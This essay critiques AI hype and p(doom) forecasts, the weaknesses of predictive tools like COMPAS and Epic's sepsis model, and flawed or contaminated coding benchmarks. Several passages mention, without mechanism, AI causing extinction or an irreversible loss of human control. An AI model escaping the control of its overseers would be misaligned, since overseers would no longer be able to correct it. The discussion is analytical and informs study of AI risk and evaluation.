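# Critiques of AI hype and of vague existential-risk forecasts

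## The dispute and its basic terms

Critics of AI hype argue that companies, journalists and researchers claim more for artificial intelligence than the evidence supports. Some of these claims are about products already on sale, such as software that grades job applicants. Others are about the future, especially the forecast that AI may one day kill everyone, which some prominent researchers now express as a percentage. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientists who wrote *AI Snake Oil*, have criticized both kinds of claim at length.

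The percentages reached a wide public in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned, warning that the technology could kill us all, and a colleague then put the chance of that above 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* gave the time frame as ten years. Other estimates range from far below 10% to near certainty. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) lists the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99%, Elon Musk at around 20%, and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei at 10% to 25% for a catastrophic outcome. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, considers any such number a wild guess and thinks doom much less likely than nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks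 underlies most of modern AI, puts the chance at 10% to 20%, but he also told CNN that people who offer such figures are "just giving you their gut feeling".

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) agree with Hinton about the gut feeling but go further, arguing in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that the forecasts are "far too unreliable to be useful for policy". They also admit that this leaves governments in an awkward position. A government that waits for concrete evidence of an extinction risk may act too late, but it cannot prepare for every imaginable disaster, and governments spend little on preparing for an alien invasion, for example.

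Governments have to choose a policy even though the dispute is unresolved. US lawmakers responded to the Anthropic warnings by seeking new rules, as the Otago Daily Times reported in *US lawmakers seek new AI rules*. President Trump has meanwhile signed orders to limit state regulation and opted for a voluntary scheme in which intelligence agencies screen the most advanced models before release, according to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026). An official who believes the 10% figure and one who thinks it is meaningless could both accept a voluntary scheme for a while, but they would soon disagree about how much liberty or money to give up for something stronger.

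### What the words mean

*AI hype* means claims about what AI does or will do that go beyond the evidence. Yascha Mounk, interviewing Narayanan for Persuasion in 2026, recalled a Silicon Valley figure who pointed at a green field in 2017 and said robots would be building skyscrapers there in eighteen months. Hype differs from fraud, since a salesman can exaggerate a product that works. Narayanan and Kapoor use "snake oil" only for AI that cannot do what its sellers advertise. A warning can also be hype if the person giving it credits AI with powers nobody has shown it to have.

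An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. An asteroid big enough to permanently end agriculture worldwide would qualify, but one that could destroy only a single city would not.

*P(doom)* is an informal name for a person's probability that AI causes such an outcome; Hinton's 10% to 20% is an example. L'Express, in *La probabilité que l'IA détruise l'humanité*, follows the *New York Times* in tracing the phrase to a Boston programmer in 2009 and credits the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky with making it popular. L'Express also attributes the September figure of 10% to Coxon, while CBS News attributes it to the colleague who stayed. Scribner points out that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society, so two researchers with identical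 expectations could honestly report very different figures.

The missing date creates at least as much ambiguity. If the 10% chance for the next ten years held for every decade after that, the chance of extinction by 2100 would be 1 − 0.9^7.4, or about 54%. If the same 10% covered the whole period to 2100, the chance per decade would be only about 1.4%. The forecast may also be conditional. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that wants to stop the development of superintelligent AI, told TVW that the median view among surveyed AI researchers is something like a 10% chance that AI kills us all "if we keep building it". That differs from the overall chance that AI kills us all, because people might stop building it.

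All these numbers are *subjective probabilities*, which express how strongly someone expects an event, whether or not the estimate is based on counted frequencies. A voter who gives her candidate a 70% chance of winning is stating a subjective probability, though that election will happen only once. An insurer's figure for a car accident differs because the insurer can support it with records of past accidents.

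*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and outcomes. A weather forecaster is well calibrated at 20% if it rains on about 20 of the 100 days for which she gave a 20% chance of rain. A single day's outcome can't establish this. A *superforecaster* is a person with a proven record of giving accurate probabilities on short-range, mostly geopolitical questions, such as whether a country will leave the eurozone or a ceasefire will hold. The term comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's long study of forecasting.

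People can also warn of extinction without making a detailed forecast. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence whose signatories asked for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. It contains no probability, date or account of how the extinction would come about. Narayanan and Kapoor strongly disagree with its substance but call it "admirably blunt", because a vague fear stated as such misleads nobody about its precision. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the safety researcher Paul Christiano, who also warned in general terms in 2026, saying that he sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control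 in the very near term.

### The critics, and where they part company

Narayanan traces his interest in the subject to hiring software. He told WBUR in *The big promises — and hidden challenges — of AI* (2024) that around 2019 he kept seeing products whose makers told overwhelmed HR departments to let AI read applications and conduct interviews. Kapoor had worked on AI at Facebook and elsewhere before his doctoral research at Princeton.

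Neither man accepts the label of sceptic. Narayanan told Mounk that AI may be as transformative as electricity, and that he is glad people are researching existential threats. A reviewer for Jotwell, a site where legal scholars recommend new work, found *AI Snake Oil* "surprisingly bullish" about language models and complained that the title doesn't describe half of the book.

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist at the Distributed AI Research Institute, reject much more than Narayanan and Kapoor do. In *The AI Con* (2025), they argue that "AI" is a marketing label for unrelated kinds of automation and that chatbots produce plausible text without understanding it. They see talk of doom as a kind of advertising, because claiming that a product might end the world implies that it is powerful. Narayanan and Kapoor think chatbots are useful and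 expect them to become more so, whereas Bender and Hanna think the sensible response to most of these products is to refuse them.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, objects on engineering grounds. He has argued since well before ChatGPT that neural networks will stay unreliable, however much data they are trained on, unless their builders add explicit symbolic reasoning. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not depend on that claim. They expect the effects of AI to arrive slowly "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly" (*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, 2025). When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor told readers who warmed to their view as a result that they had probably misunderstood it. A run of much stronger models would therefore weaken Marcus's case directly but theirs hardly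 at all. I suspect most readers would count that in their favour, but it also makes their position harder to test.

Narayanan and Kapoor's phrase "normal technology" likens AI to electricity or the internet, in contrast to a superintelligent new species. Audrey Watters, who writes about technology in education, attacks the phrase from the other side. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk she gave on 23 November, Watters (2026) asked what had changed since Narayanan and Kapoor were writing about snake oil. AI still does not work as advertised, she said, so perhaps the public has merely grown used to the deception. Like them, she dismisses predictions of doom, but she objects that "normal" places AI in a story of progress in which technology moves in one direction and everybody else adapts. Against this she cites the historian David Noble, who traced how military and corporate interests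 shaped industrial automation in post-war America. On this view, technology's direction is chosen by people, and others may refuse it.

Part of this criticism is mistaken, and Watters allows that her reading may be ungenerous. The book already welcomed generative AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly reject the idea that technology determines its own effects. But they do tell policymakers in their guide to concentrate on how society deploys AI, and a school board that would rather not deploy it may find less help there than Watters wants to give. Historians of technology do not all share her view. Four days earlier, Lee Vinsel had described people's adoption of generative AI as so normal that it is boring, in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), from his newsletter How to Think About Technology.

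### The forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped found, studies how to elicit and score predictions. In 2022 it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which AI experts and superforecasters spent months estimating the risk of extinction and trying to persuade one another. Narayanan and Kapoor consider it the best exercise of its kind so far, and they thank Ezra Karger, the lead author of its report, for comments on a draft of their critique. The superforecasters gave far lower estimates than the AI experts, so forecasters are not uniformly alarmed about extinction.

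Metaculus is a website where anyone can submit probabilities, which it scores and combines into a public estimate. One of its product managers, writing in her own name, answered Narayanan and Kapoor in *a case for nuanced risk assessment*. According to a summary attached to her post, probabilities let the public track who predicts well, and they can be used alongside scenarios and verbal judgements in policy discussions. Samotsvety, a small team with strong results in forecasting competitions, has published estimates of nuclear and AI risk.

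Daniel Kokotajlo, founder of the AI Futures Project, and his co-authors published *AI 2027* in April 2025. It is a detailed scenario in which AI systems speed up AI research and soon surpass people. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario was "eerily accurate" about the technology, and say he has conceded its failures on social effects. In 2025, the two camps were drafting a joint statement of what they agree on.

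### The texts and the three arguments

Narayanan and Kapoor's main texts appeared within about fourteen months. They published their essay on existential-risk probabilities on 26 July 2024, according to the archive of their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*. Their book *AI Snake Oil* followed in September. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published their essay "AI as Normal Technology" on 15 April 2025, and "AGI is not a milestone" appeared on 1 May. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a disputed label for AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks.) On 9 September 2025 they changed the newsletter's name from *AI Snake Oil* to that of the April essay. They announced that they would expand the essay into a book, which they planned to finish in late 2026 and publish in 2027. Their list of principal essays, which runs to August 2026,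 still describes the book as a work in progress.

These texts make three arguments. The first is that predictive AI and generative AI are different things with different failings. Predictive AI forecasts what will happen to a person or a case so that someone can act on the forecast, while generative AI produces text, images, code or actions. The second argument is that AGI is not a milestone that anyone could recognise or act on. The third is that probabilities of extinction from AI are too poorly grounded to guide public policy, though Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to them as an academic exercise.

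A person can accept any one of these arguments and reject the others. An economist might think scores for predicting reoffending fail in ways chatbots do not, and still expect a clearly defined AGI by 2035 and trust the XPT's medians. Someone else might find the term "AGI" hopelessly muddled but defend a probability of extinction, since one can ask whether anyone will be alive in 2100 without mentioning AGI. She might also doubt the first argument because one language model can both write an essay and forecast an election. A signatory of the Statement on AI Risk could regard AGI as an unmistakable threshold and see no deep difference between predictive and generative systems, yet agree that every published p(doom) is a guess unfit as a basis for legislation.

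Narayanan and Kapoor might resist some of this mixing. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they warn that combining their outlook with that of *AI 2027* risks inconsistency, and that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong about all of it. But the warning concerns their account of how technology changes society, which matters mostly to the second argument. The case against software used in hiring doesn't depend on how fast society changes, and neither does the complaint that nobody has a sound method for calculating the odds of extinction.

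## Predictive AI and generative AI

Narayanan and Kapoor first argue that a chatbot's ability to write well doesn't show that applicant-ranking software can pick good employees, because the two products do different jobs and fail for different reasons. Companies call both "AI", so a manager who has watched a chatbot draft a good letter may assume that the hiring software works too.

### How each kind of system works

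Suppose a county wants software to help judges decide whom to release before trial. The developer starts with records of past defendants' ages, earlier arrests, charges and what happened after their release. These records show whom the police caught, which is not quite the same as who committed a crime, so the developer has to choose a stand-in for crime. COMPAS, a commercial risk-assessment tool that courts across the United States use, relies on re-arrest within two years or failure to appear in court. A learning algorithm then looks for the formula that best reproduces those outcomes from the rest of the data, and the formula gives each new defendant a score. Somebody must also choose a cut-off above which a defendant counts as high risk. A low cut-off flags more future offenders but also more people who would have stayed out of trouble, and nobody can work out from the data how many of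 those are acceptable. A judge sees the result and releases the defendant, sets bail or orders detention.

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) defines *predictive optimization* as using machine learning to predict future outcomes for individuals and making decisions about those individuals based on the predictions. The definition excludes software that sends police patrols to particular neighbourhoods, because it concerns places. It also excludes programs that grade essays by imitating human graders, because they don't predict anything about the pupil's future.

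A language model, the best-known kind of generative AI, also makes predictions, but of text. Its developers split a huge collection of writing into short pieces called tokens, and the model learns to assign a probability to every token that might come next. To write, it picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats. Further training rewards answers that people prefer or that pass a program's checks, such as working code.

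Predictive and generative AI share much of their mathematics, but the developer of a county's risk score has a data problem that a language model's developer largely avoids. The next word of a document is available in the document itself, while no records include the crimes that defendants committed undetected. Mistakes are also easier to catch in generated code than in risk scores. A programmer can run the code and discard it if it fails, but a judge who detains a man because of his score will never find out what he would have done if released.

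Narayanan and Kapoor think generative AI works, although companies oversell it and people misuse it, as lawyers have done by filing briefs that cite cases a chatbot invented. But they think predictive AI often cannot do what its sellers promise when it is applied to people's futures. Better software will not fix this if the missing accuracy depends on facts that nobody has recorded or on events that haven't happened yet.

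### Seven objections to predicting people

Wang and colleagues searched 387 reports, articles and web pages for predictive optimization. They found 47 likely examples and studied eight with serious consequences for the people they assess, including COMPAS, the hiring platform HireVue and a tool that Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses to decide which families to investigate for child maltreatment. They argue that all eight share seven shortcomings.

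One problem with predictive AI is a mismatch between what the developer can measure and what the client wants to know. ImpactPro, a product of the health company Optum, predicted patients' healthcare costs to identify those with the greatest medical needs. But patients who have trouble getting care may cost little however ill they are, so someone with a low predicted cost can still have great medical needs. More accurate cost predictions would only have made this error more consistent.

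Predictive tools also work poorly when they are used on a population that differs from the one in their data. Developers built the Public Safety Assessment, a tool for pre-trial decisions, using 1.5 million cases from 300 American jurisdictions. In some places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those cases. The tool's risk thresholds are badly wrong there, so courts detain too many people.

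Even an accurate prediction may lead to a bad decision. A college might correctly predict that a student will drop out and offer her tutoring, when she is leaving because she plans to move to another city. The decision can also change the outcome. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that setting a higher bail because a defendant seems likely to reoffend can make reoffending more likely. All four researchers later co-wrote a working paper on this gap between prediction and intervention with a much larger group (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025).

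People also adapt to being scored. The LYFT score, an American proposal for allocating donor kidneys, would have favoured the patients with the most years of life to gain from a transplant. Those patients are usually younger, so people with failing kidneys would have had less reason to look after their kidneys, as losing them early would have improved the odds of a transplant. This was one reason the proposal was rejected.

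Errors will occur in any case, so the people affected need a way to challenge them. In the Netherlands, an algorithm for detecting welfare fraud led to false accusations against 30,000 parents, often based on incorrect data that they could not correct. The prime minister and his cabinet eventually resigned over the scandal. Wang and colleagues point out that a proper appeals process requires staff to explain decisions and review complaints, which reduces the savings that made automation attractive.

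The objection that predictive tools treat groups unequally rests on arithmetic. Suppose a tool assesses two groups of 100 people, and in both groups it flags 60% of the future offenders and is right about 60% of the people it flags. In a group where 50 people will reoffend, it flags 50 people, 20 of them wrongly, which is 40% of the 50 who will not reoffend. In a group where 30 will reoffend, it flags 30 people, 12 of them wrongly, which is about 17% of the 70 who will not. People who will not reoffend are therefore more than twice as likely to be wrongly flagged if they belong to the first group, though the tool looks equally accurate for both. Journalists found a gap of this kind between Black and white defendants in COMPAS scores. When groups reoffend at different rates, no well-calibrated score can equalise the rates of both false alarms and misses unless it predicts perfectly. Oregon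 abandoned a child-welfare tool after critics accused a similar one in Allegheny County of racial bias.

The last of the seven, that social outcomes are hard to predict accurately by any method, has attracted the most experimental work.

Wang and colleagues conclude that governments and companies should have to justify such a system before deploying it, and they offer 27 questions to help assess the justification. Their table of eight systems and seven shortcomings has an entry in every cell, but the entries for Velogica, a tool for life insurers, all record only partial or circumstantial evidence. They reasonably blame companies' secrecy, but secrecy could hide good performance as well as bad. They also compiled the shortcomings from past controversies, so a system that worked without controversy would have had little influence on the list. They don't think every prediction needs the same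 justification. A travel agency, for example, can do little harm if it wrongly guesses who is about to book a holiday.

### How predictable is a life?

The best-known test of the limits to prediction is the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest based on a survey that has followed thousands of American children since their birth around 2000. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020), which lists Narayanan among its many co-authors, describes the contest. The organisers gave researchers 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering the years from the child's birth to age nine. They also provided outcomes at age fifteen for half of the families. Contestants had to predict six of these outcomes for the other families, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted.

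The organisers received valid entries from 160 teams. They measured accuracy with a version of R², which is one minus the model's squared error divided by the squared error from guessing the average for everybody. A perfect model scores 1, and one no better than the average scores 0. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Because the measure uses squared errors, a score of 0.2 means the typical error is only about 11% smaller than from guessing the average, and a score of 0.05 means it is under 3% smaller.

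The organisers also built a benchmark from four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the birth, and an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it. The best entries were only somewhat more accurate than this benchmark, and many were less accurate. The teams used many different techniques, yet their predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes. Another clever algorithm would therefore probably not have improved accuracy much, at least with the same data.

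Different data might have produced better predictions. The organisers had removed genetic and geographic information to protect privacy, and no survey records everything that matters in a family. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) argues that the results therefore do not show that life outcomes are inherently unpredictable. It argues that they better support a narrower conclusion, that predictions will probably be poor with the data typically available, especially for young and marginalised people.

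Two studies strengthen the narrower conclusion. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) used the same survey to test hundreds of outcomes, with thousands of models for each. This answers the complaint that the original six outcomes might have been unusually difficult. Most outcomes were not very predictable, though some were much more predictable than others, and even for the most predictable ones the complex procedure typically added little to a simple one. The complaint about thin data is also somewhat weaker, because *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register* (2026) found the same difficulty using records that cover a whole population.

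Whether a weak prediction is better than none, as a seller might argue, depends on the decision. A school that uses a weak score to choose which families receive a leaflet about tutoring does little harm when the score is wrong, but a child-protection agency that uses an equally weak score may investigate families who have done nothing wrong and miss children in danger.

### An alarm for sepsis

Hospitals provide a stricter test of the sellers' claims, because the outcome is known within days and errors can be counted. Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, sold American hospitals a model that warns staff when a patient seems likely to develop sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. According to Healthcare Innovation, the company built the model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems.

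Epic claimed an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. The AUC, or area under the curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't, so random guessing would give 0.5. When researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays, they found an AUC of 0.63. Patient Safety Solutions' *EPIC Sepsis Prediction Tool Falls Short* (2021) reports that the model flagged 33% of sepsis cases (its sensitivity) and correctly didn't flag 83% of other stays (its specificity).

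A specificity of 83% may sound respectable, but sepsis occurred in only about 7% of the stays. Out of 10,000 stays, then, about 700 would involve sepsis, and the model would flag 33% of them, or 231. It would also flag 17% of the 9,300 stays without sepsis, or 1,581. Of the 1,812 alerts, 231 would be correct, which is 12.7%, or about one in eight. The Michigan counts bear this out. There were 2,552 cases of sepsis and 6,971 stays with an alert, and 843 of those alerts were correct, or 12.1%. (The small difference arises because the exact prevalence was 6.6%.)

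Many of the model's correct sepsis alerts did not help because clinicians had already begun treatment. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes one of the researchers on why Epic reported better figures. He said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but "We differ in our definition of the onset and timing of sepsis." He considered Epic's definition, based on billing codes alone, too imprecise to be clinically meaningful. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies with a total of 922,754 records and found similarly weak performance, with an AUC of 0.65.

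Wang and colleagues use the model to illustrate the limits on predicting social outcomes. The example fits poorly because sepsis is a medical condition, not a social outcome, and later events suggest that bad engineering caused much of the trouble. In 2022 Epic released a second version, which hospitals can adjust using data from their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems and found AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92. It outperformed the original at every site, but more than 100 organisations were still using the original in August 2025.

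False alarms were still common. With the cut-off set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged encounters involved sepsis. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, the model correctly did not flag 96% of the patients without sepsis, but four in five of the patients it flagged didn't have it, because fewer than 2% of the patients in the analysis did. A hospital can accept that many false alarms if each alert takes a nurse a few minutes, but a court would need a very different justification for detaining five people to stop one of them from committing a crime.

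### Accuracy that disappears on inspection

Some impressive results come from *data leakage*, which occurs when a model learns from information it would not have when making a real prediction. For example, a model might "predict" high blood pressure from records that include prescriptions for blood-pressure drugs. It will do very well in testing, because the prescriptions effectively reveal the diagnosis, but badly with undiagnosed patients. Epic's first sepsis model had a related weakness. Wong and colleagues note that it used antibiotics as predictors, and a doctor who orders antibiotics may already suspect sepsis.

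In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), Kapoor and Narayanan looked for this error across the sciences. They collected reviews by specialists who had found leakage in their own disciplines, and counted 329 affected papers in 17 fields. They then re-examined studies of civil war in which several teams had reported that complex machine learning far outperformed older statistical methods. Once they corrected the leaks, the complex models did hardly better than decades-old methods.

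Leakage is a good reason for a hospital or court to distrust a model's accuracy figure until someone other than the developer has tested the model on new cases. We can't tell from the count how common leakage is, because Kapoor and Narayanan looked for fields where somebody had already found a problem. Correcting a leak also doesn't prove that better prediction is impossible.

### Compared with whom?

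A judge deciding bail without software also has to guess, and may guess less accurately than the software. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, compared human predictions with those of COMPAS. They recruited 400 people online, most of whom presumably knew little about criminal justice, and showed each one 50 short descriptions of real defendants, giving sex, age, current charge and earlier offences. The participants predicted whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. They were right 62% of the time on average, against 65% for COMPAS. A simple formula using two features was almost as accurate as COMPAS, which according to Dressel and Farid used 137.

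The company behind COMPAS, equivant, disputed the figure of 137 questions. Its *Official Response to Science Advances* explained that most of the 137 items assess a defendant's needs and play no part in the risk score. It is therefore wrong to say that COMPAS uses 137 questions to do what two can do, but this correction doesn't make the product any more accurate.

*The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) raised a more damaging objection to Dressel and Farid's experiment, which had given participants only a few relevant facts and told them after every answer whether they were right. A judge gets a thick file and may never learn what became of the defendant. Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment and got nearly the same result, but when they changed these conditions, the algorithms were more accurate than the participants. In data where only 11% of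 defendants were re-arrested for a violent crime, COMPAS was right 89% of the time and participants without feedback only 60%.

That gap can be misleading, because a rule predicting that nobody will be violent would also score about 89%. Comparing rankings is more informative. In one of the experiments, participants received fuller descriptions and no feedback, and the half of offenders they ranked as riskiest included 58% of those who later returned to prison. Random choice would have captured 50%. An existing checklist called the LSI-R captured 74%, and the researchers' own statistical model captured 80%. The participants were laypeople, so the experiment doesn't show exactly how judges would have done.

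The result is consistent with decades of earlier research. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (2025) cites a 1928 study of parole in Illinois. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed studies that compared clinicians with simple formulas, and found that the formulas did as well or better in nearly all of them. Later reviews have mostly supported his finding.

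Jon Kleinberg and colleagues applied the idea to bail in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). Using records from New York City, they estimated that an algorithm could reduce crime by released defendants by up to 25% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 42% without increasing crime. "Crime" here mainly means failure to appear in court, the risk that judges were supposed to consider under New York law. Because nobody can observe what jailed defendants would have done if released, the estimates rely on comparisons between strict and lenient judges. They also come from a simulation, and real judges might ignore the algorithm's advice or follow it selectively.

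In an earlier paper, Kleinberg and colleagues argued that many policy problems need only a good prediction, just as deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs only a forecast, since the umbrella has no effect on the rain. Wang and colleagues reply that they have found no real case this simple. If defendants miss their hearings because they forget the date or can't get there, a court could help them attend, but an algorithm that only chooses whom to jail leaves out that option.

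Both sides can be right. For a court that will detain some defendants with or without a statistical rule, a tested rule is probably a better guide than a judge's hunch, and rejecting it because it makes mistakes would mean keeping a method that makes more. But this argument supports statistical rules in general, and most of the rules Meehl studied were simple enough to work out by hand. Small formulas also did nearly as well as the complex models in the Fragile Families Challenge. The credit-scoring company FICO found that complex machine learning only slightly improved on its simpler models, and kept the simpler ones because people could interpret them. A county could get most of the benefit from a printed checklist that defendants and their lawyers can read, so it would have less reason to buy a secret algorithm.

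### When language models make the predictions

Predictive and generative AI have become harder to separate since *Against Predictive Optimization* appeared. Artem Shmatko and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, adapted the design behind GPT models to read a patient's sequence of diagnoses instead of a sequence of words. They trained the model on about 400,000 participants in UK Biobank, a British health study, and tested it without further adjustment on 1.9 million Danes. The model predicts the rates of more than 1,000 diseases about as well as existing models built for a single disease. It can also generate invented future medical histories, so it is both predictive and generative.

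The distinction between predictive and generative AI still holds as a distinction between uses. An insurer that set premiums with a generative model would still face questions about whom the records leave out and how a customer could appeal, however elegant the technology.

In hiring, a language model can make matters worse. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Jiannan Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that language models tend to favour CVs they wrote themselves. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own CVs. Job seekers have long added keywords to their applications to get past screening software, but now they could gain an advantage from their choice of model without trying to cheat.

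An employer who asks a chatbot whether someone is "a strong candidate" has not named an outcome to predict. Under Wang and colleagues' definition, this may count as imitating human judgement, which would technically exempt it from their critique. Yet the employer surely hopes the answer indicates something about how the person will perform. A conventional hiring model can at least be tested against the sales figures or staff turnover it was built to predict, but the chatbot's answer is harder to test because "strong" could mean almost anything.

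Language models have done better at forecasting public events. Given a question such as whether a central bank will cut interest rates by June, a typical system searches for news, writes out reasons on each side and produces a probability, often by averaging several attempts. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench tests both people and models on such questions. In its October 2025 results, superforecasters were still ahead, with an error score of 0.081 against 0.101 for the best model. Answering 50% to every question would score 0.25. A system from the British company Mantic came eighth in Metaculus's summer 2025 Cup, a tournament open to human forecasters, and an AI has since won a Metaculus Cup.

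These results show that generative AI can do some forecasting, but not that it could predict a teenager's grades six years ahead. A question about interest rates comes with plentiful public information and usually resolves within months, while most of what will shape one child's life is never reported in the news. A tournament also measures forecasters against each other, so the winner can still predict poorly. The best entry in the Fragile Families Challenge barely improved on guessing the average for most outcomes.

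### From one person to a technology

Narayanan and Kapoor's scepticism about predicting individual lives gives little direct support to their scepticism about forecasts of AI. An actuary can estimate quite closely how many of 100,000 sixty-year-olds will die next year while having very little idea which ones, because the accidents that ruin a prediction about one person largely cancel out over a population. Some technological trends have been similarly steady. For decades, engineers successfully extrapolated the growth in the number of transistors on a chip. The Fragile Families Challenge, which tested predictions about individual lives, is therefore little evidence against a forecast that computing power will keep growing.

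But AI has only one history, so its accidents can't cancel out as they might over 100,000 histories. A war over Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced chips, could disrupt every trend at once. Forecasts may also change the outcomes they describe. If governments believe a warning of catastrophe and act on it, the catastrophe may not happen, and nobody will know whether the warning was correct. In that respect, a forecast about AI is more like a bail decision than a forecast of rain. Human extinction has no past cases to learn from, so forecasters are left to argue about what else could justify a probability.

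The mismatch that misled Optum's customers, between hospital bills and patients' health, has its most direct parallel in forecasts of AI. Forecasters often extrapolate scores on standard tests because they have no such numbers for the ability to do a lawyer's or a scientist's job. Even an excellent extrapolation can lead to a wrong conclusion if high scores turn out to be a similarly poor guide to useful work.

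## Test scores, usefulness and the charge of hype

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it reported that the model had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers. Lawyers also have to find out what a client wants, look for facts that nobody has written down, and notice when the other side is bluffing. The exam works reasonably well for people because someone who has learned enough law to pass can usually learn these other skills on the job. Some readers concluded from the score that GPT-4 would soon do a lawyer's job, but nobody had shown that a language model that passed the exam could learn the rest too.

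*Construct validity* is whether a test measures what people use it to measure. Most claims about AI progress rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that a computer can grade. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) argues that benchmark scores can mislead in both directions. They can be too high because a developer who can specify a task precisely enough to grade it can also train a model to do that task and little else. A model that always guesses, for example, will do better on a multiple-choice medical test than one that admits when it doesn't know, but a doctor would be safer with the second. Scores can also be too low. An *agent*, which is a language model that can use tools and act over many steps, may fail an otherwise easy task because a website requires it to prove that it is human. Testers also can't spend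 much time or money on each of several hundred tasks, whereas Anthropic spent about $20,000 on one experiment in which agents wrote a C compiler. A low benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that a company's claims are hype.

### Two audits of coding tests

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of whether AI can write software. Each of its 500 problems comes from a real bug in a public Python project. The model receives a description of the bug and the unrepaired code, writes a repair, and passes if the repaired code passes hidden tests. OpenAI built this version in 2024 by having experts review 1,699 problems from an older benchmark and keeping the good ones. By early 2026 the best score had reached 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models.

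OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. In one, the hidden tests call a function named "get_annotation", a name that does not appear in the problem description, so a correct repair that uses any other name fails. In another, the original programmer had fixed three faults at once, and the tests check all three although the description covers only one.

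The 59.4% applies only to the audited problems, so it amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. A model without inside knowledge would therefore struggle to score above about 84%, and the best models were already close to that. The other 362 problems may be in better condition, but nobody can tell from this audit, because OpenAI chose problems that a model had failed. Reviewing failures helps find tests that are too strict but is a poor way to find tests that accept bad repairs.

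Some models did have prior knowledge of the test. *Contamination* occurs when a model's training data include the test questions or their answers, and it is hard to avoid here because both the faults and the repairs are public. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required a parameter that the description did not ask for, and in its written reasoning the model cited from memory the software release that had introduced the parameter. OpenAI then used another model to question three leading models from different companies about the benchmark. Given only a problem's identification code, Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the description and the repair, including the line numbers.

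Contamination is especially harmful when the tests are faulty. If a test requires a name that nobody could guess, a model that has memorised the fix will pass while one that has worked out a good fix will fail, and the gap will look like a difference in programming ability.

OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that software flagged 286 of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of them broken, while a separate panel of engineers counted 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

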